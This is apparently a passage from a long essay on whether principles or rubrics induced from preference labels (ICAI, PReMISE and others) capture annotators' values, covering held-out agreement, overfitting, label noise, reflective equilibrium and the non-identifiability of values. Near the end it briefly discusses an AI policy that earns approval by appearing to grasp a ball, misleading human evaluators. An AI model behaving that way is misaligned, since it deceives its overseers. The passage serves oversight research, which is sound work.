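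The claim that the principles *state what the annotators cared about* requires more. Each principle must name a consideration that influenced the annotators' choices and that they would accept as a reason. Length could influence their choices without being a reason they would accept. Annotators also weigh considerations against each other, and as Clifford and colleagues point out, a flat list of principles doesn't specify how they combine. A constitution could therefore name every consideration correctly and still misdescribe how the annotators decided.

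Even a complete and accurate account of the annotators' reasons would not show that the principles are *a good standard for an AI system*. An annotator may sincerely care about being flattered, for example. Conversely, "admit when you don't know" could be an excellent standard even if it predicted a dataset's labels badly because the annotators consistently preferred confident guesses.

One of the ICAI experiments separates the claims in practice. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the AlpacaEval labels, so that the rejected response in each pair counted as the preferred one. They induced constitutions from the reversed labels and tested them on unseen reversed labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement was 66% with a constitution and 27% without one. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, the figures were 61% and 34%.

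The team wanted to know whether ICAI could extract and apply principles that the language model itself would resist, and with GPT-4o it could. The result also shows that the score depends little on the other two claims. The constitutions predicted the reversed labels far better than chance, but no annotator had made those choices, and hardly anyone would want an assistant that gives the answers people rejected. A reader could not tell from the 66% score alone that the labels had been reversed.

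### What the ICAI authors disclaim

Findeis and colleagues do not claim to have recovered annotators' reasons. They write that they do not show causality and cannot confirm whether the original annotators used the principles. They add in their ethics statement that they cannot claim a constitution reconstructs a person's true reasoning. Their software displays a warning to this effect whenever it generates a constitution.

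They also say that a well-performing constitution is rarely unique. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the *Rashomon effect*, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Quite different models can fit one dataset equally well, so a good fit does not show that a model describes the process that produced the data. On AlpacaEval, for example, the constitution included a principle favouring verbose or redundant responses in three of six runs on the original labels. The authors think the annotators probably did not follow this principle consciously. Another constitution from the same dataset favoured concise responses. Each run drew its own random sample of pairs, which may explain part of the difference, but readers who each saw only one of these constitutions could reach opposite conclusions about what the annotators liked.

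Non-uniqueness is more worrying when the annotators belong to an identifiable group. Findeis and colleagues warn that several explanations may fit a demographic group's labels, and that a malicious person could pick the one that supports a prejudice. They add that a constitution without harmful principles doesn't show that the dataset is free of harmful biases, since the method will miss some of them.

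The authors let users decide whether the principles are a good standard, and advise them to check each constitution against their own values before using it. The charge of circularity therefore does not contradict their stated conclusions, but it does apply to anyone who takes the agreement figure as a reason to skip that check.

### If values are only choices

One could resist the argument by denying that values are distinct from quirks. On this view, which resembles the economists' theory of revealed preference, people value whatever they regularly choose. If annotators regularly choose the longer answer, they value length, and there is no further fact about their values that a constitution could misstate. The claim about the annotators' reasons is then the same as the claim about prediction, and held-out agreement tests both.

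This view has some merit, since people often misdescribe their own motives and it can be wise to trust what they do over what they say. But annotators choose under instructions. Without the NVIDIA handbook's rule for ties, the same annotators might sometimes have chosen the longer response. If values were only choices, we would have to say that the handbook changed what they value, when it is more natural to say that they were following it.

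People also sometimes disagree with their own choices, even while making them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs as good or bad. One participant mentioned twice that they had graded an output as bad to stay consistent with their earlier grades, although they did not think it was bad. Several others wanted to change grades they had already given. The first participant's record is wrong about what they thought at the time. It is also more regular than their real opinions, so a principle induced from it would probably predict further grades of the same kind better than one that described those opinions.

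A defender could instead hold that values are the choices people would make if they were informed, unhurried and free to reconsider. That view is more plausible, but it no longer justifies the held-out test, because an ordinary label is then only evidence of the choice the annotator would make under better conditions, and a quirk is one way the two can differ. A formal result also shows that any record of choices fits many different combinations of values and errors.

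The view would also leave open what a good standard is. Even if annotators' choices settled what those annotators value, an assistant trained on the principles will mostly serve other people.

### Criteria that form during grading

Shankar and colleagues draw a broader lesson from their study that can support a subtler defence of induction. Their participants used EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging outputs, asks the user to grade some of the outputs, and then picks the automatic check for each criterion that best matches the grades. The checks can be short programs or prompts to another language model. The outputs in the study were up to three well-known people or things that a model had extracted from each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to arrive at a set of checks they liked.

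Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*, which took two forms. Five participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people at first marked an output as bad if even one item the model extracted was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

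A defender of induction could argue that if people work out their standards by judging cases, no finished standard exists before the labels do. A critic who demands a check against something independent of the labels would then be asking for something that never existed, and deriving principles from judgements about cases would be how standards form.

The finding does count against the simple view that annotators arrive with fixed values and their labels merely record them. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting them to whatever outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers amending a marking scheme as they read more of the students' work, and question whether there is a set of "ground truth" labels to find. If they are right, what the annotators cared about may differ between stages of the labelling, with no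 single description that fits the whole dataset.

But this makes things worse for induced principles. Suppose one of the participants with the proper-noun rule had graded 20 outputs under the strict version and 20 under the loose one, and had never revised any grades. A language model that read all 40 grades might write "nearly all of the items should be proper nouns", a compromise the participant never held. On a random split, the held-out grades would contain the same mixture, so the compromise could easily outscore either rule the participant actually used.

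The critic also asks for less than the defence assumes. A check can be independent of the labels even if it comes after them. The opinions participants formed after seeing a criterion written down and looking at more outputs provide evidence that their first grades did not contain. The teachers in the comparison regrade earlier work when the marking scheme changes, and Shankar and colleagues suggest that grades could become more accurate if people reassessed outputs after updating their criteria. Induction methods have no equivalent step, since they try to reproduce the labels that annotators gave on first sight.

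Even a criterion with stable wording can mean different things to different people. All nine participants had a criterion against entities with hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name that appeared as a hashtag, so that "#Nike" would produce no entry. Another accepted "Nike" as an entry if the model left out the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the hash character and matched only the second person's grades. When Shankar and colleagues asked the nine whether the final checks aligned with their grades, the answers ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale. According to the paper, low ratings came mainly from people who were still unsure of their criteria.

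All of this comes from a small sample of developers who responded to a Twitter post and spent under an hour on mostly the same task. They graded single outputs rather than choosing between two, and they had no handbook. The study shows that criteria can drift within a few dozen judgements, but not how much they drift among trained annotators judging thousands of preference pairs.

### Reflective equilibrium

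The most developed defence of reasoning back and forth between cases and principles comes from philosophy. Nelson Goodman argued that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other through mutual correction. People amend a rule if it permits an inference they can't accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and called the end point *reflective equilibrium*, a state in which a person's principles and judgements about cases agree because the person has revised both.

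In *Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight describes the method of that name as the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. ICAI looks rather like an automated version of it, since both keep principles that fit judgements about cases and drop those that don't. Because philosophers who use the method support a principle by its fit with their judgements, the charge of circularity might seem to count against most of ethics as well as ICAI.

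Some philosophers would accept that consequence. Richard Brandt objected that we have no reason to treat a person's initial confidence in a moral belief as a sign that the belief is credible, as the method does. A perfectly coherent set of beliefs may still be, in Knight's phrase, "coherent fiction". Likewise, a thousand consistent preference labels for longer answers do not make length a good reason to prefer an answer.

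Peter Singer's objection concerns where judgements come from. Many people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill several others, but acceptable to divert the trolley so that it kills one person instead. Singer suggests that the difference reflects emotional responses that evolved when people could only kill at close range, and that this history has no moral significance. A preference for long answers may have a similar explanation. When people wrote all the answers, a longer one usually meant the writer had put in more effort, but a language model can easily produce a long answer.

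Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath ask what happens if the starting points are terrible. Someone who calmly and confidently believes that killing at random is morally required seems to meet the usual conditions for entering the process, and could end up with principles that match that belief. The reversed AlpacaEval labels are a mild version of this problem, because ICAI worked as it should on judgements that had been deliberately made wrong.

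Defenders answer that these critics focus too much on the initial judgements and too little on how the method can revise them. Knight reports T. M. Scanlon's view that we learn about our judgements, and may change them, as we consider principles that would account for them. Someone who finds Singer's argument convincing can drop the judgements it discredits. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that the method is stronger if it admits suspect commitments and then assesses them than if it filters them out beforehand. Knight compares the person committed to random killing to a scientist who follows apparently proper procedure but reaches unreasonable findings because of an immovable belief in creationism.

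Reflection may not be able to achieve this. Knight cites a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither expertise nor further reflection reduced the effect. People could therefore reach an equilibrium and still keep some of their quirks. The defenders still have a reasonable case, and it depends entirely on the claim that people revise their judgements.

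In the induction methods, nobody revises the preference labels. ICAI+ and Auto-Rubric revise only the principles or rubrics that fail. OpenRubrics comes slightly closer to revising the labels, because it can drop a pair that a rubric gets wrong, but it does so without checking whether the label or the rubric was at fault. At best this amounts to what Rawls called *narrow* reflective equilibrium, where principles match a person's initial judgements apart from minor smoothing. Knight notes that Rawls and Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, described the narrow version without endorsing it. They favoured a *wide* equilibrium, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about subjects such as psychology and society.

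Daniels added a condition that closely matches the charge of circularity. The background theories must support a principle on grounds partly independent of the judgements it was meant to fit. Otherwise they only repeat the support those judgements already gave, and the principle might be what he calls an accidental generalisation. Held-out labels do not meet this condition, because they are more judgements of the same kind.

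Michael DePaul, another philosopher whom Knight discusses, thinks the condition is unnecessary because considering enough cases would weed out accidental generalisations anyway. This is the best philosophical support available for the held-out test, and considering more cases does weed out coincidences. It could also weed out a quirk if the new cases were varied enough to include many where the quirk and the value favour different responses, and if people judged those cases by the value. Drawing more cases from the same source distribution doesn't guarantee either of these things.

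The labels may not be suitable starting points in any case. For Rawls, a *considered judgement* comes from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well, and he also excluded judgements made with little confidence. Henneking and Beger did something similar when they dropped pairs with close ratings, although the ratings came from GPT-4. According to the course handout *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), Rawls set a harder condition in a 1951 paper, which he later dropped: a considered judgement must not result from consciously applying principles. An annotator who follows several pages of rules fails that condition on many pairs.

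Some defenders of the method also deny that coherence is enough. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* (2021), require that enough of the final commitments have some credibility independent of how well they fit together. For induced principles, a good share of the labels would need to be credible for some reason other than their agreement with the principles.

Another difficulty is that no single person holds both the judgements and the principles. The annotators supply labels and usually never see the constitution. Knight describes a similar split in a public form of reflective equilibrium, where a philosopher takes judgements about cases from the public and works out the principles. He lists the lack of mutual adjustment between judgements and principles as one of its challenges. But the philosopher can still reject a public judgement after thinking about it,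 which an induction program cannot do with a label.

A process that did qualify would show people the induced principles and let them change either the principles or their labels, which is close to what endorsement studies do. Rawls suggested in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* that people might want to change their judgements after learning which principles lay behind them, even if the principles fit perfectly. He cut the passage from the revised edition, but it describes a familiar experience. For example, an annotator may well be embarrassed to learn that "prefer the longer answer" accounts for most of their choices.

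Suppose the researchers respond by deleting the principle about length and keeping the one about giving reasons. In the version of the shower example where annotators chose the longer response in 14 of the 20 disputed pairs, held-out agreement falls from 68% to 64%. Unless the researchers also collect new labels, the correction will look like a loss on this test.

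## What agreement with held-out labels measures

The 68% and 64% in that example are estimates from 200 pairs. What they estimate is the chance that a judge model $J$, following a constitution $c$, picks the labelled response $\ell$ in a new pair from the same source distribution:

$$A(c, J) = P\big(J(q, y_a, y_b; c) = \ell\big)$$

Before drawing conclusions about values from the rate of agreement with held-out labels, it helps to know how closely a reported score estimates that rate, how high it could be, and what the same judge would score with other principles or none.

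### The drop from training pairs to test pairs

A good held-out score does show that the principles are more than a record of the pairs they came from. Clifford and colleagues show why researchers need to check this. They ran the original ICAI on three datasets with six language models, 18 combinations in all, and took a majority vote of the 30 selected principles on each pair. On average, the vote matched 69.5% of the training labels but only 60.7% of the test labels, so almost half of the accuracy above chance was lost on new pairs. The drop was smaller with the rewritten principles of ICAI+, from 70.2% to 64.6%.

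The run with the model DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, one of the 18, illustrates memorisation. Its selected principles averaged 88% accuracy on the training pairs they applied to. But half of them applied to no more than about two of the 520 training pairs, and a principle that applies to two pairs can easily be right on both. On the 128 test pairs, average accuracy fell to 59%, and half of the principles did not apply to any pair.

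When a judge model read the whole constitution instead of counting votes, the average drop was only about two points, from 66.4% to 64.5%. One likely reason is that Clifford and colleagues had chosen the principles to maximise the majority vote's agreement with the training labels, so chance had inflated the vote's training score more than the judge's.

### Choosing among hundreds of candidates

Much of the drop comes from selection. When a program keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates, their scores are partly due to luck. In these experiments, ICAI generated 400 candidate principles per dataset, reduced them to 100 by clustering, and then chose 30.

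Suppose 100 candidate principles are unrelated to the labels, so each matches any given label with a probability of 50%. On 65 training pairs, the standard deviation of each candidate's score is $\sqrt{0.25/65}$, or 6.2 percentage points. The best of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate would score about 66% on the training pairs and 50% on new ones. With 520 training pairs, it would score only about 55% on them. Real candidates overlap in meaning, so their scores are not independent and the true effect is somewhat smaller.

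Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe Freedman's paradox in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. An analyst picks the variables that look significant in a dataset and then fits a regression to the same data. The regression shows significant relationships even when none exist.

The case study of individual Arena users carries the same risk, because Findeis and colleagues induced and scored those principles on the same few labels. If 100 candidate principles matched labels only by chance, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them matched eight or more of nine labels. For the user with nine labels, the personal constitution averaged 94% agreement over six runs. The judge without a constitution matched eight of the nine, or 89%, so the average gain was half a pair.

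A program that looks for principles that work well together has even more chances to find a combination that fits the training pairs by luck. Clifford and colleagues compared their greedy selection with ICAI's own ranking of single principles, using the original ICAI principles. Greedy selection scored 70.5% on the training pairs, against 66.8% for ICAI's ranking, but this advantage did not carry over to the test pairs, where it scored slightly lower, 61.5% against 62.7%.

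None of this inflates a held-out score as long as the test labels play no part in the choice. If researchers run several versions of a method on the test pairs and report the best one, the reported score is again biased upward.

### When a held-out set wears out

A held-out estimate is valid because what is being tested is independent of the test data. Dwork and colleagues explain that this independence ends once test results influence what the analyst tries next, for example when the analyst uses them to tune a setting or decide when to stop.

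The damage depends on how people reuse the data. If researchers fix $k$ constitutions in advance and score them all on the same $n$ pairs, the problem is mild. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any of the scores is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$2k\, e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 400 test pairs, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a single constitution's score is within 6.8 percentage points of its true value. For 100 constitutions, it guarantees with the same confidence that all the scores are within 10.2 points of their true values, a margin only about 50% wider.

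The error can grow much faster when each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones. For an ordinary competition leaderboard, Blum and Hardt put the growth at $\sqrt{k}$. In an extreme case, someone submits 100 lists of random guesses for the 400 pairs without reading any of the prompts or responses. The best list will score about 56% by luck. If the person then inverts every list that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100, the result scores about 65%, because every list now leans slightly towards the right answers on these pairs. On new pairs it would score 50%.

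Both papers offer remedies. With Thresholdout, the algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, the analyst can use the held-out data only through the algorithm. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the held-out data, Thresholdout confirms only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with noise added. The Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so analysts can't tune to small fluctuations in the score.

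The danger of overfitting to held-out labels is easy to exaggerate. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting when they examined submissions to a machine learning contest on Kaggle, and people who induce constitutions aren't trying to game a leaderboard. But they share small datasets. Findeis and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues both used AlpacaEval, which has only 648 pairs. Clifford and colleagues also settled on 30 principles after comparing constitutions of different sizes. Making such a choice on test pairs leaves them slightly less independent, which using training pairs avoids. Fresh labels from the same source would restore that independence, but they would contain the same quirks.

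### How precise a score is

Even an untouched test set gives an imprecise score if it is small. For a score $p$ on $n$ pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Test set | Pairs | Score | Points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, main test of Findeis and colleagues | 65 | 66% | 11.5 |
| AlpacaEval, Clifford and colleagues | 128 | 66% | 8.2 |
| Arena or PRISM, Clifford and colleagues | 400 | 66% | 4.6 |
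| One dataset in the PReMISE comparison, Roy and colleagues | 3,000 | 67% | 1.7 |

A score of 66% on 65 pairs is compatible with a true value from about 54% to 78%. Findeis and colleagues average six runs, which would narrow this range if every run used fresh test pairs. They describe a new random split for each run, but the runs seem to have shared most of their test pairs. GPT-4o's scores without a constitution had a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between runs, while different sets of 65 pairs should produce one of more than 5 points. If the runs did share most pairs, averaging reduces the random variation from the induction method but not the error from the choice of test pairs.

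Only the pairs on which two principles disagree affect which one predicts the labels better. In the shower example, the principles disagreed on 20 of the 200 pairs, and the labels matched the length principle in 14 of those. Twenty flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the gap between 68% and 64% is weak evidence that length predicts the labels better than giving reasons does. With the same proportions in 400 test pairs, the split would be 28 to 12, and 40 coin flips would split at least that unevenly less than 2% of the time.

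### The ceiling set by noisy labels

No constitution can reach 100%, because annotators disagree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently picks the generally preferred response with the same probability $q$. Two annotators agree if both pick it or both miss it. If they agree 66% of the time, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.66 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2 \times 0.66 - 1}}{2} \approx 0.78$$

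Even a constitution that always identified the generally preferred response would match a single annotator's label on only 78% of pairs. Agreement this low is not unusual. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, for example, agreed on about 63% of pairs.

Some pairs are harder than others, which can only lower the ceiling. If annotators were unanimous on 32% of pairs and evenly split on the other 68%, two of them would still agree 66% of the time ($0.32 + 0.68/2$). The best possible score would then also be 66%, since nothing can beat chance on evenly split pairs. So a constitution that scores 66% might be a little over halfway from chance to the best possible score, or it might already have reached it. Researchers need several labels per pair to find out which.

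Combining labels raises the ceiling on agreement. Each AlpacaEval pair has labels from four annotators, and Findeis and colleagues used the majority label, breaking ties at random. Under this rule, four votes are exactly as reliable as three. The majority picks the generally preferred response with probability $q^2(3-2q)$, which is about 88% when $q = 0.78$.

Noise also hides differences between constitutions. If a constitution picks the generally preferred response on a share $t$ of pairs, its expected score against single labels is

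$$tq + (1-t)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,t$$

With $q = 0.78$, the factor $2q-1$ is 0.56, so a constitution that picks the preferred response ten percentage points more often will score less than six points higher.

This last calculation assumes that annotators' slips are unrelated to anything the principles mention. If tired annotators tend to pick the longer answer, a principle favoring length will score higher because of their slips. A quirk that all annotators share also makes them agree more often, which raises the ceiling for any constitution that states it. The ceiling limits how well principles can predict labels, so reaching it would not show that the principles describe what annotators care about.

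### A constitution for reversed preferences

The previous section's experiment with reversed AlpacaEval labels shows most clearly what raises the score. Findeis and colleagues tested induced constitutions and three alternatives on both the original and the reversed labels.

| What GPT-4o used | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Induced constitution | 68.5% | 66.4% |
| No principles | 72.6% | 26.9% |
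| Principles it wrote for each pair without seeing labels | 69.1% | 30.2% |
| No principles, with its answers inverted | 28.0% | 72.3% |

The constitutions for the original preferences and those for the reversed ones scored within about two points of each other, well within the margin of error. This is unsurprising because agreement counts matches between the judge's choices and the labels, and reversing both preserves every match. Any remaining difference has to come from the method or the model, for example because the model follows some principles less reliably than others.

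If researchers reported the improvement over a judge with no principles instead of the raw score, the reversed preferences would look much better. The constitution lowered agreement by 4 points on the original labels but raised it by more than 39 on the reversed ones. The gain was smaller in the larger run, at nearly 28 points, but still far beyond chance with 324 test pairs.

As the bottom row of the table shows, inverting the judge's own answers scored 72.3% on the reversed labels, more than the induced constitution did. This method uses only the information that the labels are reversed. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may bring out an "opposite persona" in the model, which then picks the worse response even where none of the principles applies. A constitution could therefore gain many points without accurately listing what sets the two responses apart.

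Still, a user with an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know in advance whether to invert the judge's answers, and ICAI fit the labels without that information.

### What the judge scores without principles

Clifford and colleagues give another example of how little we can learn about principles from their score. They induced two constitutions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations on often controversial topics, using a different language model for each. The constitutions scored 65.7% and 66.0% on 400 test pairs, a difference of about one pair. One favoured responses that express understanding of the user's concern and focus on relationships, while the other favoured giving practical advice on managing cash flow and avoiding mention of earlier recipe failures. Clifford and colleagues chose these two runs because their scores were close, but the difference in content is still striking. Principles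 about recipes and cash flow can apply to few conversations, which raises the question of what the judge would have scored without them.

Roy and colleagues measured this on a large scale when they compared PReMISE with five other sources of rubrics. They used four datasets: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a set of expert votes from Arena. Three judge models applied the rubrics to held-out pairs, using two prompt formats. The judge either read all the criteria and gave a verdict, or scored each criterion before giving one. Each judgement was the majority result of five attempts.

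The original rubrics and the repaired version of PReMISE averaged between 65.0% and 68.7% overall. AgentEval, which writes its criteria from a task description and uses no preference data, scored 68.2%. That is higher than ICAI's 67.5% and about the same as two other methods that learn from preferences, AutoRule and CritiQ.

The appendix of the PReMISE paper also gives results for the judges with no rubric. One of the six combinations of judge and format is unusable, because DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer in the requested format when it had no rubric. The other five give these averages:

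| Rubric given to the judge | Learned from preference data | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 68.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | Yes | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, keeping criteria that favour the chosen response | Yes | 68.5% |
| AgentEval | No | 68.2% |
| AutoRule | Yes | 68.1% |
| CritiQ | Yes | 67.9% |
| ICAI | Yes | 67.8% |
| PReMISE, before that step | Yes | 65.1% |

Roy and colleagues write that a rubric should improve a judge's predictions over those of the same judge without it. On average, none of the rubrics clearly did. Repairing the PReMISE rubrics, by dropping criteria that don't favour the chosen response often enough, raised their score by more than three points, which brought the judges back roughly to where they had been without a rubric. There were small gains in places. For example, the repaired rubrics scored 0.8 points above no rubric when DeepSeek-V3 gave a single verdict. But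 they scored 1.7 points below when the smaller judge Qwen3-32B rated each criterion, and Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the method falls short on that judge.

Agreement depended far more on the dataset than on the rubric. In the five usable combinations, judges without a rubric matched 81% to 84% of GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback but only about 56% to 61% of the expert votes from Arena, so a paper could raise its headline score by 20 points just by switching datasets.

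These results don't show that the rubrics are wrong. Language models learn from so much human feedback that a judge may already apply most of the annotators' standards, in which case writing them down would add nothing to the score. Written standards could still be useful, because people can read and edit them. Findeis and colleagues make this point about AlpacaEval, and consider the score most informative when the preferences are unrelated or opposed to the model's own. In one of their synthetic datasets, the labels followed arbitrary rules such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 38% of those labels without a constitution and 87% with one, although the constitution was derived from the same 30 pairs. The principles clearly carried information that the judge lacked. In the PReMISE comparison, a score of 68% is no evidence that a rubric has captured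 anything, because the judges score just as high without one.

### Controls for a held-out score

A held-out score therefore needs comparisons, each of which removes one possible source of the agreement.

In the no-principles baseline, the same judge labels the same test pairs without a constitution. The prompt format has to work equally well with and without one. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59.1% in the format where it refused to answer and 67.8% in the other. A researcher who used only the faulty format would have credited almost any rubric with a large gain.

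**Generic principles.** The judge receives criteria that someone could have written without seeing the dataset, such as AgentEval's. This comparison shows what the labels contributed beyond common sense about good answers. Findeis and colleagues made a similar comparison in the third row of the AlpacaEval table, where they adapted the PopAlign method so that the model wrote its own principles for each pair, without any labels. This scored 69.1% on the original labels, while the induced constitution scored 68.5%, so the labels had added nothing measurable to what the model could think of by itself.

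To create a baseline, the researcher replaces every training label with a coin flip, reruns the whole induction method, and scores the new constitution on the real test labels. This score may be well above 50%, because the language model will still generate plausible reasons for random choices and the judge will still be biased toward some responses. Only the real constitution's margin over this baseline reflects information in the training labels. Reversed labels wouldn't work as a baseline because they contain the same information as the original labels.

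A single shuffled run could be unusually good or bad, so it is better to do several. If the shuffled labels are as good as the real ones, the real run has a one in 20 chance of beating all of 19 shuffled runs. Findeis and colleagues estimate that their main AlpacaEval experiment cost about \$2.20 per run, so 19 more runs would cost about \$42.

A run of ICAI without its testing and filtering steps comes close to this control. Agreement with the reversed labels fell from 66.4% to 40.8%. The training labels probably contributed more than this drop shows, because the model had access to real labels when it proposed the candidate principles.

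Passing all three controls would show that a constitution contains something true about this dataset's labels that the judge, common sense and chance don't supply. That can easily be a quirk. NVIDIA's annotators, for instance, had instructions to lean towards the shorter response when two seemed equally good. A judge without principles wouldn't have this rule, a generic list probably wouldn't include it, and shuffling the labels would erase it, so a principle that stated it could beat every control. "Prefer the accurate answer" might beat none of them, because the judge already prefers accurate answers. The controls measure what is distinctive about a dataset, which excludes the values its annotators share with everyone else.

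## Why choices alone do not separate values from quirks

Readers can misread a principle in two ways even when it beats every control on a large test set. The principle may name an attribute, such as accuracy, that only accompanies the one annotators responded to, such as length. Or annotators may have responded to the named attribute because they mistook it for something else they value. Labels on pairs where the two attributes diverge can settle the first doubt, but settling the second requires an assumption about the annotators or another kind of evidence, however many labels there are.

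### Two attributes that go together

In an invented dataset, the longer response is also the more accurate one in 80% of pairs. The annotators never check facts. They pick the longer response except in a random 20% of pairs, where they pick the shorter one by mistake.

"Choose the longer response" therefore scores 80% on held-out pairs. "Choose the more accurate response" makes the same pick in the 80% of pairs where length and accuracy coincide, and matches 80% of those labels. In the remaining pairs it picks the shorter response, which matches the label only when an annotator slipped:

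$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The accuracy principle scores 68% even though none of the annotators looked at accuracy. Many of the rubrics in the PReMISE comparison scored about the same. A researcher who tested only this principle might well conclude that the annotators cared about accuracy.

Now suppose researchers edit the responses so that length and accuracy are unrelated, and the longer response is more accurate only half the time. The same annotators then label the new pairs.

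| Principle | Original pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer response | 80% | 80% |
| Choose the more accurate response | 68% | 50% |

The length principle already scores 12 points higher than the accuracy principle on the original pairs, so a researcher who tested both could have found the answer there. This gets harder as length and accuracy coincide in more pairs. If this overlap is a share $s$ of pairs, the accuracy principle scores $0.2 + 0.6s$. At 95% overlap it scores 77%, and the two principles disagree on only about ten of 200 test pairs. At 100% both score 80%, and more labels from the same source distribution will never separate them.

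*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as a causal inference problem. To learn how each attribute affects the labels, researchers need some chance of seeing every combination of attributes. For instance, if questions about work always receive formal answers, no analysis can separate the effect of topic from that of tone. Researchers can supply the missing combinations by editing responses, as several experiments have done.

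### The right attribute, mistaken for something else

The edited pairs show that length drives the labels in this dataset, but not why. The annotators may value length, or they may value accuracy and take length as a sign of it. Either way, they would pick the longer response in every pair, edited or not, apart from the random slips. But if their labels produced an assistant that pads its answers, annotators who value length would be happy with it, while those who value accuracy would be dismayed.

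Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, discuss a real case of this kind. People watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. Anyone who knew what the evaluators believed could attribute their approval to the grasp they wanted, not to the hand's position.

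Their proposal is to model what evaluators believe about each feature of the behaviour, and to treat feedback as a response to those beliefs. Applied to the example, let $l$ be a response's length, and let $v_l$ and $v_a$ be how much an annotator values length and accuracy. If the annotator believes that a response is exactly as accurate as it is long, their rating is

$$v_l \, l + v_a \, l = (v_l + v_a)\, l$$

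Only the sum of the two values affects the choice. An annotator who cares only about length, one who cares only about accuracy, and one who cares equally about both will all give the same labels. Even if we knew the annotators' beliefs perfectly, we couldn't identify their values here, because they hold the same belief about every response.

Lang and Forré call what remains the *ambiguity*, and prove that it disappears when the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover the feature combinations that can occur. In the example, annotators would need to judge the accuracy of some responses separately from their length, such as a long answer containing an error they recognise. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) reports simulations in which the evaluator's beliefs were known. In three of four cases, accounting for those beliefs led to the best policy when ordinary training did not. The paper adds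 that any remaining ambiguity can still make the result unsafe.

With an ordinary preference dataset, a researcher knows neither the beliefs nor the values and has to infer both from the same labels.

### Any values can fit any choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how little the choices constrain that inference. They describe a person by two parts. The *reward function* $R$ contains what the person values. The *planner* $p$ contains everything that turns those values into behaviour, including false beliefs, biases and lapses. Together they produce the *policy* $\pi$, the person's choice in every possible situation:

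$$p(R) = \pi$$

The first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. The proof is to let the planner produce $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and can predict every choice. Here, then, even with 100% held-out agreement, the annotators' values could be anything.

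Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring the simplest explanation, a rule known as Occam's razor. The paper's main result is that simplicity doesn't help. It constructs three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. For an annotator who always picks the longer response, they look like this:

| Planner and reward | What the annotator values | How the annotator chooses |
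|---|---|---|
| $(p_\pi,\ 0)$ | Nothing | Picks the longer response regardless of any values |
| $(p_g,\ R_\pi)$ | Making exactly the choices they make | Takes the action they value most |
| $(-p_g,\ -R_\pi)$ | Avoiding exactly the choices they make | Takes the action they value least |

In the second row, $R_\pi$ gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and $p_g$ is a *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This row assumes that people choose what they value. Someone who reads the induced principle "select the longer response" as a statement of what annotators value makes the same assumption, perhaps without noticing.

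The paper measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Take any explanation $(p, R)$ that fits the person's behaviour. A program that produces it needs only a short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the policy itself. The absurd explanations need only the policy and another short instruction, so they come close to that minimum:

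$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the lengths of the extra instructions, which are small in any reasonable programming language. The same reasoning applies to the other two rows. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann extend the result to measures that also count a program's running time, though the second and third rows then need an added assumption.

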